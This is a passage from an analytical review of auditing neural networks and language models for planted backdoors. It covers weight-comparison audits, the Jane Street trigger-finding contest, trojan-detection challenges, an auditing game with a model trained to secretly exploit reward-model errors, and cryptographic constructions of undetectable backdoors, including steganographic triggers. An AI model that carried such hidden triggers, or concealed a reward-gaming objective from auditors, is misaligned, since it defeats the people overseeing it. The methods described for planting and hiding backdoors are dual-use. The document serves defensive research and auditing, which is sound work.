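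Goworek and colleagues also used a control that audits of this kind ought to copy. They shuffled the weights within each matrix and asked the same question again. Astra and Opus 5.5 had named the right game every time, but their accuracy fell to chance on the shuffled networks, so their earlier answers had come from reading the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%. An auditor's confident answer is weak evidence about a model if the auditor would give the same answer for shuffled weights.

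The project took three days, and AI models wrote most of its code, which no outsider has reviewed. Its results are best read as early measurements on small models.

### Comparison with a clean reference

The false alarms in these studies arise largely because clean models have many odd neurons and embeddings. An auditor with a trusted earlier copy can subtract its weights from the audited model's, so a neuron that was already extreme in the original shows no change. If the audited checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing the files is enough, and any difference is a reason to reject it. A Lazarus edit would change fewer than ten of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer and nothing else.

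When the checkpoint is supposed to be a modified version, the auditor has to ask what kind of change to expect. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while planted neurons change a few weight vectors by a lot. For each neuron, the auditor can compute the relative change

$$c_n = \frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{audited}} - v_n^{\text{reference}}\rVert}{\lVert v_n^{\text{reference}}\rVert},$$

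do the same for the input weights, and look for outliers. If fine-tuning has moved most neurons by 1%, a neuron whose weights someone has replaced will stand out.

Comparing models' behaviour would be a poor substitute for reading their weights. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and two edited copies completed 37 each, but with only one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be due to chance.

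Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the original, unmodified ones. The paper's own tests did not meet this standard, since none of them used reference weights. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update. The detection study did not include this comparison, so how well it separates planted neurons from legitimate changes has yet to be measured.

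The method's most basic weakness is that it needs a trusted copy to compare against. An outsider auditing a closed model usually has none. A published original doesn't help if an insider tampered with the model before its release, though the developer can still compare its own successive checkpoints if it kept them out of the insider's reach. A published base model also helps only if the auditor can confirm where the file came from, and some developers sign their model files for this purpose.

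Some edits are small and spread out, and an auditor who looks only for a few heavily changed neurons can miss them. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to state a particular falsehood and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on benchmarks. The edit was a rank-one update, which can change every row of a weight matrix slightly, all along the same direction. An auditor should therefore also examine the overall pattern of differences between the original and suspect weights, because a simple change confined to one matrix would be hard to explain as ordinary fine-tuning.

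Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, changes nearly all of them. An auditor who knows the exact procedure can apply it to the reference weights too and compare the two results. Merging several models is harder to account for, because the auditor would need all the original models and the method used to combine them.

Heavy retraining is the most serious obstacle. After enough of it, every neuron has changed, so a planted change can fall within the normal range. If the attacker plants the backdoor through the retraining itself, using poisoned examples, there may be no small set of altered neurons to find. The 190-million-parameter model that the Turing Institute poisoned in extra training is a simple case of this. Astra had both versions of the model but did not know which was the original and could not subtract one from the other. An auditor who could do so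 and knew which was the original could measure every change, but would still have to work out which of the 190 million small differences make the model respond to a trigger.

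## Blind contests in which the trigger was kept secret

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves can unintentionally tune it to those backdoors. In a blind contest, one group plants a backdoor and other people look for it without knowing the trigger. Success is then stronger evidence that a detector works, because nobody could have tuned it to the answer. Failures are also more likely to become known, because the organiser can count the entrants who found nothing.

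### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released four language models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. One was a small warm-up model. The other three had 671 billion parameters each, and their weights took up around 600 gigabytes per model, too much for a home computer to handle. Entrants could download the weights of all four models. For the large ones, they could also use an online service that returned answers and activations, within a daily quota.

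Jane Street did not reveal which models it had started from, but entrants worked it out. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account, identifies the warm-up model as a modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models as modified copies of DeepSeek-V3. Both originals are public, so entrants could subtract the original weights from the modified ones. They found that Jane Street had changed only feed-forward weights in the warm-up model and only attention weights in the large models, so an auditor looking for planted neurons in the large models would have found none.

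Entrants knew that every model had a trigger, but not what it was or what it did, beyond Jane Street's promise of "dramatically different behavior".

Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, both written by entrants, relay those results.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Solved by |
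|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 of about 100 entrants |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | The next state of the board, worked out cell by cell | 3 entrants |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

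Neither of the revealed triggers depends on a rare token. Digits, full stops and the letter O are among the most common tokens in any vocabulary, so a scan for under-trained tokens would have missed them all.

### Solving the warm-up by exaggerating the change

The simplest successful method did not look for the trigger at all. Entrants took the difference between the audited weights and the clean ones, multiplied it, and added it back:

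$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{audited}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the clean model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the audited one. At about $\alpha = 5$, the warm-up model began to write "one point six one eight zero three three", the start of the golden ratio, without any trigger. Lower values gave less consistent results, and at $\alpha = 10$ the model wrote gibberish.

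A short calculation suggests why this works. In the warm-up, a single component dominated the difference in each changed matrix, so for a running vector $x$,

$$\Delta W x \approx \sigma\,(r \cdot x)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction that the change responds to, $w$ the direction that it writes, and $\sigma$ its strength. The trigger presumably lines $x$ up with $r$. Ordinary text does so only weakly, but if it does so a fifth as strongly as the trigger, then $\alpha = 5$ makes up the difference. The layers are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. It does explain why the payload can appear with no trigger present, and why a much larger $\alpha$ wrecks the model, since it also magnifies everything else that the extra training changed.

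Knowing the payload, the astrophysicist guessed that the trigger involved mathematical constants and tried pi. When he asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the warm-up model gave the golden ratio. Many other prompts, including some about the constant $e$, produced the same answer, so he doubted he had found the real trigger. According to Jane Street, the trigger had turned out broader than intended and often fired when a prompt just mentioned "pi".

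*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes another check of the payload. The two entrants started from an almost empty prompt and built up text token by token, favouring tokens to which the audited model gave a much higher probability than the clean model did. After about 100 tokens, several of the highest-scoring texts contained the golden ratio. This method needs a clean reference model and access to token probabilities, but not the audited model's weights.

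The entrants then ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient-based search program, with the golden ratio as the target. It quickly found working triggers of two or more tokens, most of them containing some form of "pi". The best single token, " PI", did not set off the payload, so a one-token scan might have missed the backdoor even though a loose mention of pi was often enough to activate it. In earlier tests by other researchers, gradient searches had failed to recover planted triggers. Here the gradients could guide the search because the entrants knew the exact payload and the trigger was broad.

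Two published detection methods did poorly in this contest. The same two entrants adapted the search for recurring fragments from Microsoft's scanner, but the strings it produced set off nothing unusual. Because they had changed the search, this doesn't show that Microsoft's own tool would have failed. They also tried Anthropic's activation test for sleeper agents, which picked out harmless but unusual strings about as well as real triggers, so a high score showed only that a prompt was unusual. Still, both methods were tested under the conditions an auditor would face, on a backdoor that somebody else had designed.

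### Reading the first large model's trigger from its weights

The astrophysicist spent about a month studying the large models using only prompts and activations, but made no progress. On the last day, he began examining the weights.

A standard decomposition, the singular value decomposition, splits a weight difference into components like the one above, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, w_k\, r_k^{\top}.$$

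For a matrix that reads the residual stream directly, each $r_k$ lies in the same space as the input embeddings. An auditor can therefore rank every token $t$ in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding lines up with the strongest direction,

$$s(t) = \frac{|r_1 \cdot E_{\text{in}}[t]|}{\lVert r_1\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{in}}[t]\rVert},$$

and read the top of the list as a hint about what the change responds to.

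DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so he had many lists to narrow down. He compared the directions across layers and noticed that those in layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first model were similar. Their lists shared tokens containing "O" or ".O". He gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, which proposed the Game of Life after a few rounds of prompts.

In this game, a grid of live and dead cells changes step by step. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. When he gave the model a three-by-three board, it listed each cell with its number of live neighbours and then printed the next board. The two boards in his account are correct in all 18 cells. Large model 2 misidentified the first of these boards as a drawing of a diamond.

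Some small changes to the prompt disabled the trigger. The model answered normally when "Solve this:" appeared above the board or when the board used "X" instead of "O". Many trigger scanners place each candidate next to an ordinary question, so they could have tested the right board and still missed the trigger.

Kruger reports that Jane Street listed this decomposition, which he had also used on the same model, among three winning approaches. His lists were full of "." and "O" tokens and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. He discarded these as noise because they looked like ordinary high-frequency tokens, and kept "October". *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, which also decomposed the differences, reports a clean-energy theme in some of the model's later layers, with tokens such as "renewable" and "atmospheric". The calculation only ranks tokens, so somebody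 still has to guess which of them matter. Three entries applied much the same mathematics to the same model and arrived at a board game, a month and an environmental theme.

Kruger now thinks he should have amplified the weight difference, and that this would have shown the Game of Life unambiguously. That seems too confident, since the other pair amplified the difference in the large models and got encyclopedic text in various languages. The astrophysicist suspects that the method works better for changes to feed-forward layers than for changes to attention, which mainly alter how information moves between positions.

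### Triggers that the official result did not confirm

On 23 March, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models. He tested each one by asking it to say "I hate you" 100 times, a phrase borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. The large models refused until he added a particular system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. After the results came out, he posted a correction saying he had been wrong about every model.

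He had worked carefully for six weeks. He logged 5,131 test results, rented clusters of graphics processors, and had five AI models debate the evidence. The October prompt, for example, passed a set of comparisons in which neither other months in 2025 nor October in other years had any effect.

| Claimed trigger | Large model | Evidence in its favour | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Current date: October 2025" (Kruger) | 1 | Other dates had no effect | Wrong |
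| "Current year: 2025." (*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*) | 1 | The model wrote less secure code, repeatedly | Wrong |
| A long string of mixed tokens (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*) | 1 | The search failed on the clean model | Wrong |
| "You are Edward Earth." (Kruger) | 2 | Both names stood out in the weight difference | Not confirmed |
| A long string that makes the model repeat "REF" (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*) | 3 | Three methods pointed to the same theme | Not confirmed |

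The number of attempts is part of the explanation. If one harmless prompt in a thousand turns a refusal into compliance, a search through 5,131 prompts will find about five of them. Each will work again on a second try, because the effect is real. Repeating the test rules out random variation in the output but does not show whether anyone planted the behaviour. Kruger attributes the results to the models going along with a role that the prompt suggested, as chat models often do.

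Whether the year prompt looked like a precise trigger of the kind used in *Sleeper Agents* depended on which other prompts it was compared with. With no system prompt, the first large model wrote a login check that used hashed passwords. With "Current year: 2025." it compared plain passwords, which is less secure. The effect vanished when the entrant removed the colon, moved the sentence into the user's message or changed the year to 2026. But the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced the effect, as did the single word "Hello." The model's choice between two ways of writing the function was evidently unstable, and small changes to the prompt could change it.

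The same entrant had a promising lead on the second model, a wrapper that imitated a call to an external tool. When the wrapper contained a request for a haiku about spring, rain or the ocean, the model answered in the same machine format, but it did not do so for autumn, Paris or Berlin. He then tried the spring prompt on the first model and got the same kind of answer, which ruled out his best candidate with little effort.

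*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* adapted the gradient search to run on a 671-billion-parameter model in under an hour, and found a string for each large model that made it repeat a certain word. Searches for triggers that would produce one model's word on another model, or any of the words on the original DeepSeek-V3, failed, which suggested that each behaviour was specific to its model. However, the string found for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

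These comparisons could show that Jane Street's training had changed the model, but not that Jane Street had intended this particular change. Training a model on a narrow task tends to have side effects, and the third model was especially erratic. The astrophysicist also saw it repeat itself endlessly, for instance when he typed "banana", and several entrants got it to produce German text, which Jane Street listed among the false positives. A better comparison would be a copy of DeepSeek-V3 trained in the same way on harmless examples. Any equally striking strings that the same search found in that copy would be side effects.

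A developer who mistook the "October" prompt, a side effect, for the trigger and trained the model to ignore it would have left the real trigger in place.

### Earlier contests

Older contests made the task easier by revealing the payload. In the language-model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, published the outputs they produced, and asked entrants to work back to the triggers. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, where recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted ones. Sampling sentences that resembled the published example triggers did about as well. Entrants could find plenty of strings that forced the model to write the listed outputs, but most were not the planted triggers. The models were small by current standards, so the score is mainly of historical interest, but entrants in 2026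 also mistook accidental triggers for planted ones.

In a 2024 contest at a machine-learning security conference, entrants searched for universal backdoors in several language models. These are secret strings that make a model comply with harmful requests when added to any prompt. Entrants could score each candidate string by checking whether the model complied. Jane Street's entrants had no such way to score candidates, and the method Kruger tried misled him.

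In TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, teams submitted detection programs, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. A program had to estimate the probability that a model contained a trojan, but did not need to name the trigger. Many rounds used image classifiers and older text models, and large language models were added late. This design has an advantage over a public puzzle because the hidden test sets included clean models, which made false alarms visible.

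### An auditing game with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing exercise. The researchers trained a model at Anthropic to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, without admitting that this was its goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

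The target was a hidden objective, which is easier to observe than a trigger because it can influence answers to many kinds of request. An auditor may notice its effects in ordinary conversation and work back to the cause. A model that reacts only to a Game of Life board shows no sign of that behavior until someone enters one.

Access to the training data probably helped a lot, because the data included texts about the errors that the model had learned to exploit. Jane Street's entrants had no training data to search, where thousands of boards drawn in "O" and "." would have been hard to miss. However, it is impossible to tell from the game how much of the difference between teams came from the data, because the fourth team also lacked the weights, and a single team's failure may have had other causes.

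### Access, effort and small numbers

The astrophysicist's solution to the first large model relied on the weights and a clean reference, which many auditors lack. He thinks the decomposition might work on the audited weights alone, with more noise, but he did not test this. Before the results came out, Kruger described how an entrant might have solved all three large models through the online service alone, but his plan would have led to the same wrong triggers.

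Time and computing power did not reliably predict success. Kruger worked for six weeks without finding a correct trigger, while the astrophysicist found one in a day after a month of failure and a few hundred euros spent on rented machines, most of which did not help. Nobody knows how many hours the roughly 100 entrants spent in total, or how many of them seriously attempted the large models. The lack of solutions for the second and third models therefore shows only that this group did not find the triggers in a few months. Two entries independently noticed that the second model leaned towards mathematics, and a specialist team with more time might have been able to use such hints.

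The contest also could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report a backdoor in a clean model. Every model had a backdoor and every entrant knew it, so no entrant could be wrong in saying that a model had one. In a real audit, the same habits could lead an auditor to report a backdoor in a clean model with confidence, and even to provide a reproducible trigger. To measure how often this happens, an organiser would have to include clean models and let entrants answer that they had found nothing.

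The contest also had only three large backdoored models, and entrants solved one. If the three were a random sample of such backdoors, the 95% confidence interval for the share that a similar contest would solve would run from about 1% to 91%. But one organiser built all three from the same base model and changed the same kind of layer in each, so they were not a random sample.

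## Proofs that some triggers cannot be found

Two of the large models in Jane Street's contest went unsolved, though a better team with more time might have solved them. Cryptographers have proved that no team could find certain other triggers in several kinds of model, assuming that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

### A network that checks a hash

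Another puzzle from Jane Street, a neural network with about 2,500 linear layers, shows the basic idea. The network returns 0 for almost every short text it is given, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Solvers had all the weights and had to work out what the network did.

A student named Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers compared 16 numbers computed from the input with 16 target numbers stored in the network. For a computed number $v$ and a target $t$, they calculated

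$$\text{ReLU}(v-t-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-t) + \text{ReLU}(v-t+1),$$

which for whole numbers is 1 if $v = t$ and 0 otherwise. The network returned 1 only if all 16 numbers matched.

Alex first tried to run the computation backwards. He wrote the network as a system of constraints, simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and gave it to a program that searches for solutions. When that failed, he tried another formulation with 200,000 variables. The search program cut these to 20,000 in a day and then got no further.

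Alex then considered which function a puzzle designer would choose to defeat such a search. Hash functions were an obvious candidate because they turn text into a short scrambled number and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The pattern of layer widths in the network repeated 32 times, which fitted several common hash functions. He compared the network's internal values with the output of each, and MD5 matched.

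He now knew what the network computed and could read the target hash from its weights, but he still didn't know the input. He spent two days on an error in how the network handled long texts, but it was the designer's mistake and didn't help him find the input. In the end he had to guess. Hints in the puzzle pointed to two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried the 100 million pairs formed by the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

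Guessing worked because the designer had deliberately chosen an easy input. If the input had been a random string of 16 keyboard characters, Alex would have understood the network just as well but never found the input. There are about $4 \times 10^{31}$ such strings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over a quadrillion years.

An auditor could reject this network without finding the trigger, because the whole-number weights and the comparison at the end show that it checks for one. An attacker would want to hide that check as well as the trigger.

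### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build the model so that any application is approved once a few inconspicuous details are changed, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

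In their definition, a backdoor consists of two programs. The first replaces the honest training program and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. This change is the trigger, and it may differ from one input to the next.

An auditor's test is any program $A$ that examines a model and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones:

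$$\text{Adv}(A) = \bigl|\Pr[A \text{ flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[A \text{ flags } h]\bigr|,$$

where $h$ comes from honest training, and the probabilities cover the randomness in both the training and the test. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it eventually stays below $1/n^c$ as $n$ grows. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not.

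Under white-box undetectability, $A$ receives a complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. Under black-box undetectability, $A$ can only submit inputs and receive the model's outputs.

The definition compares a backdoored model with the output of one training method. A backdoor that is undetectable among models trained that way can therefore be obvious among models trained differently. The definition also concerns what happens as $n$ grows, so an auditor cannot use it to determine how large a model must be before a given test stops working.

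### A check that only a signature passes

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any training procedure. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many signed messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

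In the backdoored classifier, a signature check runs alongside the original model. If the input contains a valid signature, the attacker's answer replaces the model's. On all other inputs, the two classifiers give identical answers. A test that can only submit inputs will therefore notice a difference only if it happens to submit a valid signature, which gives

$$\text{Adv}(A) \le \Pr[A \text{ forges a signature}] \le \text{negl}(n),$$

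with $\text{negl}(n)$ a negligible quantity. An auditor who could reliably detect the backdoor would have broken the signature scheme. A copy of the original model to query doesn't help, because finding an input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

The attacker also remains the only one who can make new triggered inputs, even after other people have seen some. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor "non-replicable". An auditor who finds a triggered input in a server log has good evidence of a backdoor but cannot use that input to list others the attacker might send.

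An auditor with the weights may well find the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to conceal it, but no efficient method will produce an input that passes it. The researchers also describe a version that takes up only four layers and looks more like a normal network, but they could not prove that it escapes a white-box audit.

### A pattern hidden in random weights

For auditors who can read every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger theorem about a much narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for networks with a single hidden layer. The weights of the hidden layer are random and never change. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the classifier returns the sign of

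$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr).$$

Each $g_i$ is a random vector from the normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The attacker runs this training method correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The vectors $g_i$ now come from a distribution that looks normal, except that for one secret vector $s$, every product $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 1.5 or 2.5. Adding $s$ to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

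$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+s) + b_i)\bigr) \approx -\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr).$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The vectors bunch together in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction $s$, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in the directions at right angles to $s$. Someone who knows $s$ can see the layers at once, but for anyone else, distinguishing these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built new encryption methods on them.

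The proof turns any efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient solution of the lattice problem. Given a batch of vectors of unknown origin, an auditor with such a test could use them as the $g_i$, train the output layer in the usual way, and run the test on the finished model. The result would reveal whether the vectors were normal or had the hidden layers. Since training is efficient too, the whole procedure would efficiently solve a problem that is supposed to have no efficient solution.

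This theorem holds even if the auditor has the training data as well as the weights, so proof of correct training on the agreed data is not enough for the bank unless it also covers the random numbers. With this backdoor, unlike the signature version, anyone who has an input and its triggered version can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other, because the same vector $s$ works for every input.

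The theorem also limits certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method produces honest models whose answers never change when an input changes slightly, and an efficient program never certifies a model that lacks this property. The program must reject every backdoored model, and because it cannot distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, it must also reject nearly all the honest ones, although they have the property.

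In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that ordinary numerical software is enough to carry out this construction. They compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean models, and their statistical tests found no difference. The theorem predicts this result, but passing a set of tests cannot confirm a claim about all efficient tests. Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the link to lattice problems. The theorem also doesn't specify how large a model must be to keep the backdoor hidden, so a determined attempt to solve the lattice problem might still expose a backdoor in a small model.

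Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on a problem called sparse PCA, in which someone receives a set of vectors and has to decide between two possible sources:

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta\, v v^{\top}).$$

The first is the normal distribution. The second varies slightly more in one secret direction $v$, which involves only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 of them. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method does well when the extra variation is small enough. They base this mainly on a link to the planted clique problem, where the task is to determine whether a large random network contains a hidden group whose members are all connected to one another.

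### Obfuscated networks and language models

Neither white-box proof covers deep networks in general. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result to deep networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that a company obfuscates every model after training and before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data.

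Kalavasis and colleagues use a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Kalavasis and colleagues convert the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. They prove that an attacker can add a backdoor before the obfuscation and that no efficient test will detect it, even with access to all the weights. This backdoor is also non-replicable.

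The proof compares three programs: the clean model, the same model with a lock that no key fits, and the same model with a lock that has a working key. The first two always behave identically, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The second and third differ only in a number stored in the lock, which is truly random in the second and the output of a pseudorandom generator in the third. The generator stretches a short secret of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Only $2^{\lambda}$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible numbers have a matching secret, so a truly random number has one with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. An auditor who can't distinguish the programs in either pair can't distinguish the clean model from the backdoored one.

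The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have a candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation based on well-studied assumptions, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor can also avoid this backdoor simply by refusing obfuscated models. The theorem compares one obfuscated network with another, so it does not apply to a model whose developer releases the weights as training left them. Obfuscation would also defeat most other white-box methods, because an auditor could no longer find the original neurons and embeddings.

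Language models pose an extra difficulty for the attacker. An image or a loan application contains numbers whose last digits can carry a hidden message, but text does not. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function $\sigma$, which hides a message $m$ in a prompt $x$ so that another function can recover it:

$$\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(x, m)) = m.$$

The researchers don't construct such a function, but they illustrate the idea with a code in which a normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit key would then need 128 words, about half of them misspelled, which a reader would surely notice. With a subtler code, the trigger would have no fixed wording, so a scan of tokens or phrases would not find it. The researchers leave open what non-replicability should mean for text.

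### Two attempts on modern image classifiers

In May 2026, two groups tried to extend white-box undetectability to networks used in practice. Both worked with image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, backdoor a classifier that has already been trained. Their attack adds a faint pattern along a secret direction to some of the weights near the output and hides it with random noise. To prove that the backdoor is hard to detect, they need an honest model for comparison. Random Fourier features come from a known distribution, but there is no known formula for the weights of a trained network, so they use the original classifier with noise and no pattern as their reference. They show that the noise leaves the classifier's answers unchanged if the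 original classifies images by a sufficient margin. They then prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from this reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

Their experiments test only whether three existing detectors notice the backdoor. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the detectors' average advantage was 0.12. A detector with that advantage that flagged 10% of clean models would flag about 22% of backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network.

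The backdoored models also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. This seems inconsistent with the proof, in which noise alone doesn't change any answers. If the backdoor caused the loss, an auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could detect it using labelled images. The theorem concerns very large networks, so the results need not contradict it, but the networks in the experiments may be too small for its guarantee to mean much.

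Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the choice of reference because honest developers don't normally add noise to a finished model, so the noisy version is not a natural example of a clean one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector should not flag a model that does its job and has no trigger. That is reasonable for a backdoor detector, but an auditor may prefer to reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights.

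Eggen and colleagues instead created a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes of image apart. They tested this on a Vision Transformer and on ResNet18, an older type of image network. None of the five defences tested, which included deleting dormant neurons and then retraining, disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. This is unsurprising, since ordinary images also use the direction that carries the backdoor.

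To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but they do not claim a proof. They may be right, though nobody has reduced a recognised hard problem to this one, as Goldwasser and colleagues did for random Fourier features. A test that detects this backdoor would therefore not contradict any existing belief about cryptography.

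Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proofs based on sparse PCA do not fully meet the strict definition. The auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but it need not be negligible. An advantage of 1% is useless for judging a single model, but an auditor with about 10,000 independently made models from the same supplier could combine the evidence to find out whether the supplier plants backdoors.

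### Recognising a triggered input when it arrives

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study this possibility as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker starts with a function $f$ and receives a trigger $x^*$, drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce a modified function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender has no clean copy of $f$ and must recognise the trigger when it arrives. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability.

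Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A class is efficiently learnable if a program can accurately approximate any function in it from a reasonable number of random examples. The defender runs the suspicious function on $m$ random inputs, trains a new function $g$ on the outputs, and raises an alarm whenever $g$ and the suspicious function disagree on a new input.

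The defence works because the random inputs probably miss the places where $f^*$ differs from $f$, so $g$ learns the original function. If $g$ is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs, then

$$\Pr[\text{the defender misses the trigger}] \le m\varepsilon + \eta.$$

With 10,000 examples, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and an $\eta$ of 1%, the defender misses at most 2% of triggers. If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

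Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch with three questions handles an eighth of them. The attacker may change the answer for only a tiny fraction of inputs, so the trigger must follow an unusually long branch. The defender can detect it by counting the questions, which takes hardly longer than running the tree. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn decision trees from random examples.

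At the other extreme, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so the same is true for the class of all neural networks. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but nobody has proved this.

For a large language model, training a fresh copy on the suspect model's answers could cost as much as training the original, and the copy would make many errors of its own. Assuming a random trigger also favors the defender, because a real attacker chooses the trigger and can pick an input on which any copy is likely to be wrong.

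### How far the proofs reach

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the auditor can see | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Answers only | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Proof, if lattice problems are hard |
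| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Proof outline, if planted clique is hard |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Deep networks after obfuscation | Weights | Proof, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Pattern under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Weights, but not the original model | Proof against a noisy reference, if sparse PCA is hard |
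| Strengthened direction (Eggen and colleagues) | ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer | Weights, but no clean model | Conjecture and tests |

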